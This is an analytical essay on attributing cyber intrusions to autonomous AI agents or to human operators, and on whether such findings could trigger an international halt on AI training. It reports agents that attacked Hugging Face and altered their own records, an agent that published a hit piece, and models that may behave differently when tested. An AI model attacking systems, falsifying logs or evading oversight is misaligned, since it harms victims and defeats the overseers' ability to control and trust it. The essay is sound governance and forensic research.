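The other Lazarus clues add little to the 18, because someone who forged the header would probably have planted them too. When a clue is easy to fake, the chance of forgery matters much more than the chance of coincidence.

Kaspersky caught the forgery because the header didn't match the rest of the file, but investigators can't count on such a mismatch. In 2019, the Russian group Turla posed as Iranian hackers after breaking into their network and stealing their tools, according to ClearanceJobs' *False Flag Attacks Resurface in Cyber Warfare* (2021). The tools were genuine, and investigators became suspicious partly because Turla had also used them alongside its own. A state might even want a false flag to look clumsy, as an expert suggested in a Carnegie Endowment interview (2017), so exposing a forgery doesn't always reveal who was behind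 it.

### Hiding behind an agent, or hiding the agent

An operator who wants to avoid blame can claim that an agent acted alone. In early 2026, an agent called MJ Rathbun published a post attacking a software maintainer who had rejected its code. Its anonymous operator later came forward and denied ordering the post. In The Shamblog's *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, the maintainer gives a 75 per cent chance that the agent acted on its own, 20 per cent that the operator directed or approved the post, and 5 per cent that a human wrote it or prompted a chatbot to write it.

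Victims rarely publish estimates like this, and it is useful to have one. The case against a human author is good, because the agent worked for 59 hours without a break and published long posts faster than a person could have researched them. But the operator could have sent it a message at any point in that time, as The Shamblog acknowledges, so the unbroken activity barely helps to separate the explanation given 75 per cent from the one given 20. Much of the remaining evidence comes from the agent and from the operator, who had a reason to play down their own part. The operator had also used several providers, so no single company had the whole record. I would have put the two figures closer together.

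Humans also hid behind agents on Moltbook, a social network supposedly for AI agents only. *The Moltbook Illusion* (Li, 2026) cites security researchers who traced the site's claimed 1.5 million agents to about 17,000 human accounts, and an investigation that found people could post as any agent. None of the six viral trends Li studied, such as agents founding a religion, began with a clearly autonomous agent.

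The opposite deception is to make an agent's attack look human. An operator might do this to keep an effective tool secret, and a developer that had lost control of a model might want investigators to look for a human criminal. A halt agreement would give states reasons to try both deceptions. The agent might also mislead investigators without being told to, as the Hugging Face agents did when they altered their own records.

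The table ranks the signs roughly from cheapest to most expensive to fake.

| Sign | To make a human look like an agent | To make an agent look human |
|---|---|---|
| Speed, volume and hours | Very cheap, since any script is fast | Cheap, but the intrusion takes longer |
| Comments, language, spelling mistakes, a claimed model name | Cheap, since they are only text | Cheap, since an instruction may be enough |
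| Writing style and habits over a long session | Moderate, and easier with a model's help | Moderate, since one lapse can reveal the agent |
| Repairs within seconds that fit unexpected errors | Very hard without using an AI | Cheap, since the agent can wait |
| A log from the operator's machine | Moderate, since it has to match the victim's records | Moderate, for the same reason |
| Matching records from the provider, the victim and a separate network monitor | Very expensive, since it means deceiving or corrupting several organisations | Very expensive, for the same reason |

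The direction of the deception matters when weighing repairs. Dozens of fast, fitting repairs are good evidence that an AI chose the steps, because anyone who wanted to fake them would more or less have to use an AI, but their absence is poor evidence that a human chose the steps.

In *Signals in the Noise*, Bollinger, Aboserie and colleagues (2026) drew on 14 expert interviews to rate twelve signs that an AI is operating outside human control. They gave the lowest value to continuous, inhumanly fast activity, which they called "easily mimicked". They gave a high value to doing far more than a task requires and to using great skill for a trivial goal. These two signs may work well for an agent that isn't trying to hide, but an operator could produce both by telling an agent to be thorough and giving it a silly target. Bollinger and colleagues also rated traffic to model providers highly.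 This traffic is harder to hide, unless the intruder runs an open-weight model on their own hardware.

### What a finding should contain

For readers to judge it, a finding such as "80 per cent autonomous" needs to say what the percentage measures and include a range that reflects what investigators couldn't establish.

*Foundations for Investigations of Agentic AI Systems* (2026), a study of the records left by the agent software OpenClaw, suggests a way to estimate the lowest and highest plausible human share of the actions. Investigators trace each action back through the log and decide whether a user directly instructed it, the agent inferred it from an ambiguous instruction, the agent initiated it, or the evidence doesn't show which. Suppose they classify 40 consequential actions as 10 instructed, 6 inferred, 16 initiated by the agent and 8 unknown. The human share is at least 10 out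 of 40, or 25 per cent. If they count the inferred and unknown actions as human too, it rises to 24, or 60 per cent.

Investigators should also check who wrote each instruction, because when one OpenClaw agent delegates work to another, the first agent's message can appear in the second agent's log as if a user had written it.

Investigators should state a likelihood ratio only as precisely as their data allow. The Forensic Science Regulator allows an exact figure if it comes from a large, relevant dataset, but only an order of magnitude if the data are limited. Experts who rely on experience alone should describe the strength of the evidence in words and say that other experts may disagree. On the Regulator's scale, a ratio in the tens means the evidence is "more probable" under one explanation than the other, one in the hundreds means "much more probable", and one below about 3 doesn't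 help decide between them. If experts combine ratios of different quality, they should report the result only as precisely as the least precise ratio.

Some forensic scientists want a stricter standard. *What should a forensic practitioner's likelihood ratio be?* rejects ratios based on personal judgement and calls for estimates from data, with their precision stated. By that standard, nobody can yet give a likelihood ratio comparing an AI agent with a script in a real intrusion. The Regulator's approach is more practical for now, as long as investigators don't present their judgements as measurements.

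A finding for the invented case might read:

> We estimate that a human directed 25 to 60 per cent of the 40 consequential actions. The log is more probable if a human gave orders during the operation than if nobody did. This assessment rests on experience, not on measured error rates, and other experts could reasonably disagree. We have high confidence that a human gave some orders, but low confidence in the percentage. We did not obtain the operator's chat messages or the second provider's records. We would withdraw the conclusion if another agent wrote the messages that we attributed to a human.

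The sentence on confidence has two parts because one clear order can prove that a human was involved without showing how much. The last sentence is there so that other investigators know what to check first.

### No dataset with known degrees of human control

To measure how often these methods are wrong, researchers need intrusions where they already know how much a human directed. No public dataset of such intrusions appears to exist. Companies almost never release the evidence behind their threat reports, according to *A SoK for SoCs* (2026), and raw logs don't mark which events matter.

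The closest datasets each lack something essential:

- *A SoK for SoCs* describes replays of five real campaigns, with 10 to 22 steps each, on a small test network. The researchers know what happened at each step, but they carried out the steps themselves from published reports, so the timing and decisions aren't the original attackers'.
- *Benchmarking and Exploring the Capabilities of LLMs for Attack Investigations* (2026) offers 51 scenarios whose labels separate attacks from harmless activity, not human attackers from AI ones.
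- *Guarding Against Malicious Biased Threats (GAMBiT) Experiments* (2025) records professional-style attacks on a realistic network, including keystrokes, commands and traffic. All the attackers were human.
- Choudhary and colleagues have humans, bots and AI agents, but in web browsers. Their human data come from people solving CAPTCHAs, the puzzles that websites use to keep out bots, so a detector may partly be recognising the task.

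Moltbook shows what can go wrong when a method can't be checked against known cases. Agents there wake up on a schedule, typically every four hours or more, so Li measures how regularly each one posts by dividing the standard deviation of the gaps between its posts by their average. Li treats a result below 0.5 as a sign of autonomy and one above 1 as a sign of human influence. Of the 9,838 agents with at least five posts, 15.3 per cent fall below 0.5 and 54.8 per cent are above 1. The Shamblog cites roughly the second figure as the share of activity from humans posing as bots, which Li didn't measure. In an intrusion, evenly spaced actions would more naturally suggest a script than an AI agent.

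The main check on the method was a 44-hour shutdown, after which every agent needed a human to reconnect it. Of the agents that posted in the first six hours afterwards, 87.7 per cent had irregular timing, compared with 36.9 per cent overall. This is some evidence that irregular agents had attentive operators. But unless the researcher removes the shutdown gap, an agent that posts exactly every four hours can also look human-influenced, because one 44-hour gap among 20 four-hour ones raises its score to about 1.4.

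Li also found almost no association between timing and signs of human influence in what the agents wrote, and concluded that the two capture different kinds of influence. It's also possible that at least one of them doesn't measure human influence. Li acknowledges that the study has no posts known to be autonomous or human-prompted, so it can't show which explanation is right.

A proper test would put people with scripts, people relaying a chatbot's answers, supervised agents and unsupervised agents on identical networks with the same goals. The organisers would record every human instruction, including those given outside the agent's log, and ask some participants to disguise who was in control. Investigators would see only the evidence a victim normally has, ideally without knowing it was a test. To show their false positive rate was below 1 per cent, they would need to judge about 300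 human-run intrusions without calling any AI-driven.

Part of this work could start now. Anyone with a method for detecting AI intruders could run it on the GAMBiT recordings and count how many of the human attackers it wrongly labels as AI.

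## Whether this evidence could support a halt agreement

An investigator might be able to conclude only that a human directed between 25 and 60 per cent of an intrusion's consequential actions. If an agreement required a halt whenever the human share fell below 40 per cent, that finding would not establish whether a halt was required. A treaty body would still have to decide, probably within weeks, and at least one government would have reason to dispute the decision.

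### Four facts to prove

To halt training because of an attack, the body would have to establish four facts, and no single organisation is likely to hold the evidence for all of them.

| Fact | Evidence that could prove it | Who usually holds it |
|---|---|---|
| An intrusion happened | Logins, commands and copied files, confirmed by a separate network monitor | The victim and its hosting company |
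| An AI chose the steps | An agent log in which each choice follows from the last result, or failing that, many fast repairs that fit unexpected errors | The model provider or operator for the log, the victim for the repairs |
| Human direction stayed below the limit | Original prompts, later messages, old instruction files, approvals, interviews | The operator, one or more providers, sometimes a chat service |
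| The agent ran on a particular developer's model | Request records and account data, or a rerun of the logged prompts | The developer, or a company that hosts the model |

The limit on human direction is the hardest to prove because an order could have come through any channel, and setting the limit as a percentage would add disputes over which decisions to count. An agreement meant to catch loss of control could instead apply only if no human told the agent to attack anyone, picked the victim or approved a step after the start. The police would then handle cases where an operator launched an agent against a list of victims, however little the operator did afterwards.

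Rerunning the logged prompts may be a better way to identify the model than comparing writing styles. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a working paper from the research institute RAND, lists six obstacles to making a model repeat its output exactly, such as random sampling and rounding differences, and proposes a fix for each. If the developer had recorded the right settings, inspectors could feed the prompts to the model and check whether it produced the same words. A match would be very strong evidence that the logged output came from that model, though the log could still contain false tool results or omit a human's orders.

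A treaty body would also start with the least access to the evidence. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (Dehghantanha and Homayoun, 2026) describes a hypothetical financial firm whose AI assistant begins steering clients towards a fraudulent product. The firm can read the prompts and logs, and the model's provider can examine its weights and training data. An outside regulator sees only the model's inputs and outputs unless the provider cooperates, so its conclusions deserve the least confidence. Dehghantanha and Homayoun find no standard mechanism for providers to disclose such evidence, and they warn that a provider can update a model without announcing it, which makes later tests hard to compare with the original event.

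### What the draft agreements cover

The most detailed draft is *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a US non-profit. A council of the United States and China would govern it. Its provisions on inspections, disputes and enforcement cover forbidden training, chips and research, so a cyberattack by an AI would not trigger any of them.

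Under MIRI's draft, a state can request a challenge inspection, a short-notice visit to a suspected site, on "credible information" about dangerous AI activities. If the council agrees, the host state has 24 hours to grant access. States may also act on "credible evidence" that someone is trying to build superintelligence in breach of the agreement, and as a last resort may destroy AI hardware by military force. "Credible" isn't among the twenty terms the draft defines, so it is unclear how much more proof a state needs to use military force than to request an inspection.

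The draft treats unauthorised training above the limits as an attempt to build superintelligence, so inspectors only have to measure the training and don't have to prove intent. An agreement triggered by attacks has no equivalent measurement, because the dispute is over who gave the orders.

Baker and colleagues' proposals cover the use of thousands of AI chips over several months, but an intrusion may need only a tiny fraction of that computing power. To protect privacy, they suggest that companies could keep usage data for perhaps a few days, or keep only a small random sample. That may be enough to check large-scale computing, but not to investigate an intrusion. If a provider keeps a random 1 per cent of its sessions, there is a 99 per cent chance that it has discarded the session investigators need. Companies could afford to keep the data, since Baker and colleagues estimate that storing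 it would add about 0.01 per cent to the cost of running the model.

Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, comes closest to this question by considering whether states could relax limits on AI after a period without AI-related incidents. Finke considers such a period weak evidence of safety and notes that it may be unclear whether to blame an AI system or its user, owner or manufacturer. One database lists 211 of the 370 incidents it counted in 2025 as caused by malicious actors. Finke still rates the absence of incidents as highly verifiable, which seems too optimistic for cyberattacks.

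Two other proposals also appear to set no test for how much a human directed an attack, and no standard of proof for applying such a test. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) bases its "pause button" on the amount of computation used in training. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) lists as an open question how states could carry out costlier and more reliable checks, such as sending inspectors or reviewing logs, after a first monitor raises an alarm.

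### Who would want the wrong answer

The AI's developer may hold the log needed to determine whether an AI or a human ran the intrusion, and may also have the most to lose from a halt. OpenAI publicly identified its own models as the Hugging Face attackers, but no halt depended on that admission. If a halt had depended on it, the company would have had reason to search its records slowly or to suggest that a human had steered the agents.

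Aviation handles a similar conflict by separating the airlines, the regulator and the accident investigators. *Beyond Training* (2026) argues that without this separation, operators tend to suppress incident reports or regulators tend to politicise them. It also supports separating reports from liability. A halt that automatically followed a truthful report would tie reporting to a penalty. An agreement could instead promise developers who report an incident within, say, two days an inspection before any halt, and reserve the automatic halt for developers who hide an incident.

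Accident investigators have also had to divide responsibility between an AI developer and a person. *FALC* (2026) cites the US National Transportation Safety Board's inquiry into a fatal 2018 crash involving an Uber self-driving test car. The board assessed both the company and the safety driver, and published a docket of 44 items. But the inquiry took 20 months, even though the investigators had the car and knew who was in it.

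Baker and colleagues point out that in nuclear non-proliferation, a refusal to cooperate can count as a sign of a violation. Similarly, an agreement could deny the benefit of the doubt to a developer that can't produce the records of a session. This should apply only to records the developer had a duty to keep. Otherwise a hostile state could attack through a customer account for which the provider keeps no logs, and their absence would count against the provider.

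People can supply what logs leave out, such as an order given by phone. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) rates protected whistleblowing and interviews by international inspectors as highly feasible within a year. These methods would work better against a developer, which has many employees, than against a lone operator nobody can find.

A rival state may want a halt and could stage an incident to trigger one. Finke warns of a similar tactic, in which someone stages incidents to keep limits on AI in place. A state whose companies are behind would gain most if the halt applied only to the developer whose model the attacker used. It could run that model through stolen accounts and keep its own orders out of the log. If the halt applied to everyone, the state would also have to stop its own training, which would reduce its incentive to stage an incident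 but not remove it.

A state that leads in AI has the reverse incentive, to pass off a runaway agent's intrusion as an ordinary crime. MIRI's draft makes this easy for the United States and China, the two most important states, because inspections require consensus and either state can block an inspection of its own laboratories. The draft models its inspections on the Chemical Weapons Convention, but under the convention an inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of the executive council votes to stop it.

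Victims also have reasons to withhold their logs, though these are less obvious. The logs may contain customers' data, reveal security failures that invite lawsuits, or show an adversary what the victim can detect. A defence ministry may not even admit the intrusion. Inspectors could examine the logs on the victim's premises and report only their answers to agreed questions. That protects the data, but a state facing a halt would have to trust the inspectors. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) suggests a technical body with staff from several signatories as one option, which would at least let the accused state have one of its own people present at the inspection.

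### Six days at OpenAI

The METR and Redwood investigation shows what outsiders can get from a cooperative developer. OpenAI first offered two days on its premises, then extended this to six days over three visits. It set the dates the investigators could study. The two sides agreed on seven questions. OpenAI had requested the last one, which was whether the benchmark had contributed to the behaviour. OpenAI could redact any non-public information from the report, and it sent four rounds of feedback or redactions before publication. The investigators took no payment but used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models.

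The investigators' scope excluded OpenAI's safeguards, its own investigation and its planned remedies. It also excluded whether the incident was part of a wider pattern, how the behaviour arose in training, and whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances. The investigators couldn't run the research model behind most of the attack, because OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted it. OpenAI also redacted some details of how it had trained and used that model, and allowed only thirty direct quotations from the agents' reasoning.

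Critics called the investigation too small and too narrow. Some denied that it was independent, because OpenAI could redact the report and would decide whether to invite the same people back after the next incident. Greenblatt and his METR colleagues acknowledge that they knew a harsh report might discourage other developers from letting outsiders in, and that this influenced their judgement calls in drafting. They still stand by their conclusions.

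There is also a good case for the terms. OpenAI gave the investigators access while its own inquiry was still running, provided a much fuller set of transcripts after they raised doubts about missing ones, and let them interview nine researchers. They state that OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions beyond the removals noted in the report. The report appeared 44 days after the last recorded action at Hugging Face. If the investigators had demanded unlimited access, they might have faced a long negotiation and produced no report.

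According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, METR had earlier said that such investigators should be able to run the models involved, read complete transcripts, interview staff and search the training data. The investigators got the interviews and most of the transcripts. This was enough to judge fairly confidently whether a human had ordered the attack, but a poor basis for predicting whether the next model would do the same.

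The main problem for a treaty body is that all of this access was voluntary. Inspectors would need the right to choose the dates and search terms, to copy the relevant logs before anyone edits them, and to publish findings that the developer dislikes. The developer could still ask them to remove trade secrets, but someone else should settle disputes over redactions.

### How states accuse each other now

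States already attribute cyberattacks to one another without any of these rights. In 2015 a United Nations group of government experts agreed that accusations against states "should be substantiated", and that tracing an attack to a state's territory or infrastructure may not be enough to attribute it to that state. The General Assembly endorsed the group's report, which set no standard of proof. In 2018 Britain's attorney general argued that international law doesn't oblige a state to publish the evidence behind an attribution, and the United States has taken a similar view.

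Governments usually announce who they think was responsible, with a phrase such as "almost certainly", and ask allies to join the attribution. Britain used that phrase in February 2018 when it blamed the Russian military for NotPetya, destructive malware that had spread in June 2017. The US brought charges over Olympic Destroyer 32 months after the attack. Such delays are acceptable for sanctions or indictments, but a halt that began 32 months after an AI escaped control would be of little use.

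These attributions also concern which state is responsible, and an accuser can establish that without knowing whether a human or an AI chose the steps. A state that launches an AI agent is as responsible as one whose officers type the commands. The nearest legal test concerns private groups, whose acts count as a state's if they act on its instructions or under its direction or control. In its 1986 judgment on Nicaragua, the International Court of Justice held that funding and arming a group wasn't enough, and that the state must have had effective control of the particular operations. A halt agreement could borrow this idea by making the test whether a human directed the particular attack, rather than whether a human started or paid for the agent.

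International bodies have used different standards of proof. The International Court of Justice requires "fully conclusive" evidence for charges of exceptional gravity against a state. The team that identifies users of chemical weapons in Syria for the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons requires "reasonable grounds". A veto can also end an investigation, as Russia's did in 2017 when it blocked the renewal of an earlier joint investigation by the organisation and the UN. The organisation's members created the new team by majority vote the next year.

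### Who can demand the records

The EU's AI Act probably gives a public authority the broadest existing powers over developers' records. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to demand documents and information from providers of general-purpose models, evaluate the models or appoint experts to do so, and fine providers that refuse. Providers of models that pose systemic risk must also report serious incidents.

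But the Commission can use these powers only to check compliance with the Act, not to settle a dispute between Washington and Beijing. The Act requires six months of automatic logs for "high-risk" systems, such as those that screen job applicants, but a general coding agent normally isn't one. The Act also exempts research and testing before a model reaches the market. OpenAI had never released the model behind most of the Hugging Face attack, so it could argue that the exemption covers those records.

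Police can go further in criminal cases, but they work more slowly across borders. Under the Budapest Convention on Cybercrime, one member state can ask another to have data preserved for at least 60 days while the requesting state prepares a formal request. The United States is a member, but China isn't. A halt agreement would therefore need its own preservation order, which the treaty body could send to every plausible developer within hours of a credible report. Preserving a log doesn't reveal its contents, so states could let the body issue these orders on weak evidence and require stronger evidence before anyone reads the log.

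### Two false triggers a year

Suppose a treaty body reviews 200 human-directed intrusions a year, and wrongly classes 1 per cent of them as AI-driven:

200 × 0.01 = 2 false triggers a year

The chance of a year without a false trigger is 0.99<sup>200</sup>, or about 13 per cent. Requiring a second test with the same error rate to agree would reduce the expected number to 200 × 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.02 a year, or one every 50 years, but only if the two tests' errors are independent. The second test would not prevent a false trigger if both relied on the same forged log.

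The body will also miss real cases. Suppose agents that nobody told to attack carry out another five intrusions a year, and each test detects 80 per cent of them. In the row for overlapping errors, the second test repeats 30 per cent of the first test's false positives and 60 per cent of its misses.

| Rule for a halt | False triggers a year | Real cases missed, out of 5 |
|---|---|---|
| One test | 2 | 1 |
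| Both tests must agree, independent errors | 0.02 | 1.8 |
| Both tests must agree, overlapping errors | 0.6 | 1.4 |
| Either test is enough, independent errors | 4 | 0.2 |

Requiring agreement nearly eliminates false triggers if the errors are independent, but almost doubles the number of missed cases. Whether this is a good trade depends on the cost of each mistake. If a false halt costs *F* and a missed case costs *M*, a halt is worthwhile when the probability that the case is real exceeds:

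*F* / (*F* + *M*)

If a missed case and a false halt are equally bad, the threshold is 50 per cent. It falls to 10 per cent if a missed case is nine times as bad as a false halt, and rises to 80 per cent if a false halt is four times as bad as a missed case. A government that fears losing control of AI and one that fears losing its lead will set very different thresholds, so they would have to agree on one before a case arises.

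Triggers are also less reliable when real cases are rarer. With five real cases a year, a single test produces four correct triggers and two false ones, so 67 per cent of its triggers are correct. With only one real case a year, 29 per cent of the same test's triggers would be correct.

These figures apply only if nobody is trying to cause an error. A 1 per cent error rate measured on ordinary crimes is a poor guide to the rate for intrusions staged to look like the work of an escaped agent. If a state staged ten such intrusions in a year, and each had a one-in-five chance of fooling the body, they would add two false triggers on average, doubling the total.

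It is also nearly impossible to show that two tests err independently. To show that the tests together wrongly flag fewer than one in 10,000 human-directed intrusions, researchers would have to try them on about 30,000 such intrusions without error. In practice, the body could only choose tests that are likely to fail for different reasons, such as one that uses the provider's log and one that uses a network monitor run by someone else.

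### Trigger, inspection or test

The best argument for making an attack the sole trigger is that a real event, such as an AI knocking out a payment network, is harder to dismiss than a laboratory test, which companies can dispute for years. Baker and colleagues point to the Cuban Missile Crisis and the 11 September attacks as shocks that led to unusually quick cooperation between states. An automatic rule agreed in advance would also leave less time for lobbying.

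The argument against an automatic halt is much stronger at present. The body would be acting on evidence that the accused may control and that people would have an incentive to forge, and nobody has measured the error rates. The trigger also works only after an attack, so an agent that escapes quietly would never set it off. An automatic halt might be defensible if the developer admitted the facts, or if its complete log matched the victim's records and a separate network monitor. But somebody would have to collect that evidence first, so in practice an investigation would come before the halt.

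Opening an inspection requires far less proof. It could go like this:

1. The victim's government submits its evidence, and the treaty body orders the likely developers to preserve their logs.
2. The developer's government replies within five days, the time MIRI's draft allows for clarifying a concern.
3. If doubts remain, inspectors read the logs on the developer's premises and interview staff.
4. If the developer obstructs them, the body can order a precautionary pause, which Baker and colleagues would reserve for extreme cases because switching off computing clusters is so expensive.

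Two false alarms a year would then mean two unnecessary inspections, well within the 20 a year that MIRI's draft allows in each country. The pause could also expire automatically. Under the same draft, the head of the technical body can tighten training limits immediately in an emergency, but the change expires after 30 days unless the council approves it.

A rival could use weak accusations to trigger an inspection and see a competitor's models. If the attacker ran an open-weight model on private hardware, the developer has no log to inspect. States may also be reluctant to request inspections. *Governing dual-use technologies* (2024) credits challenge inspections with a crucial role in making the chemical weapons ban effective, but as of 2025 no state had requested one. Under the START nuclear treaties, by contrast, the United States and Russia routinely inspected each other's sites. Regular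 visits to check that developers keep complete logs might therefore do more good than challenge inspections that governments hesitate to request. Even with these drawbacks, an inspection is the best use of the evidence because it can obtain records that victims lack.

A treaty body could also use an attack to decide what to test. Inspectors could rebuild the victim's network in isolation, give the model the task it had at the time, and measure how often it attacks when no human tells it to. They would know exactly what the humans did in the test, could repeat it, and could let both states watch. MIRI's draft already lets its technical body require tests of permitted models and use the results when revising the limits on training. Finke mentions restricting systems that can carry out cyberattacks autonomously at a given level, but adds that nobody has a specification of capability levels that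 would withstand attempts to game it.

A model may behave differently in a controlled test than it does elsewhere, especially if it recognises the set-up. The developer may also have withdrawn the model, as OpenAI did. Even if a model attacks in none of 100 runs, its true attack rate could still be about 3 per cent, or 300 in every 10,000 agents, and OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents in the July tests.

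The tests can also be dangerous, since the Hugging Face intrusion began during one. Inspectors would have to cut off every route to the internet, including the server that supplies software packages, before testing what a model can do.
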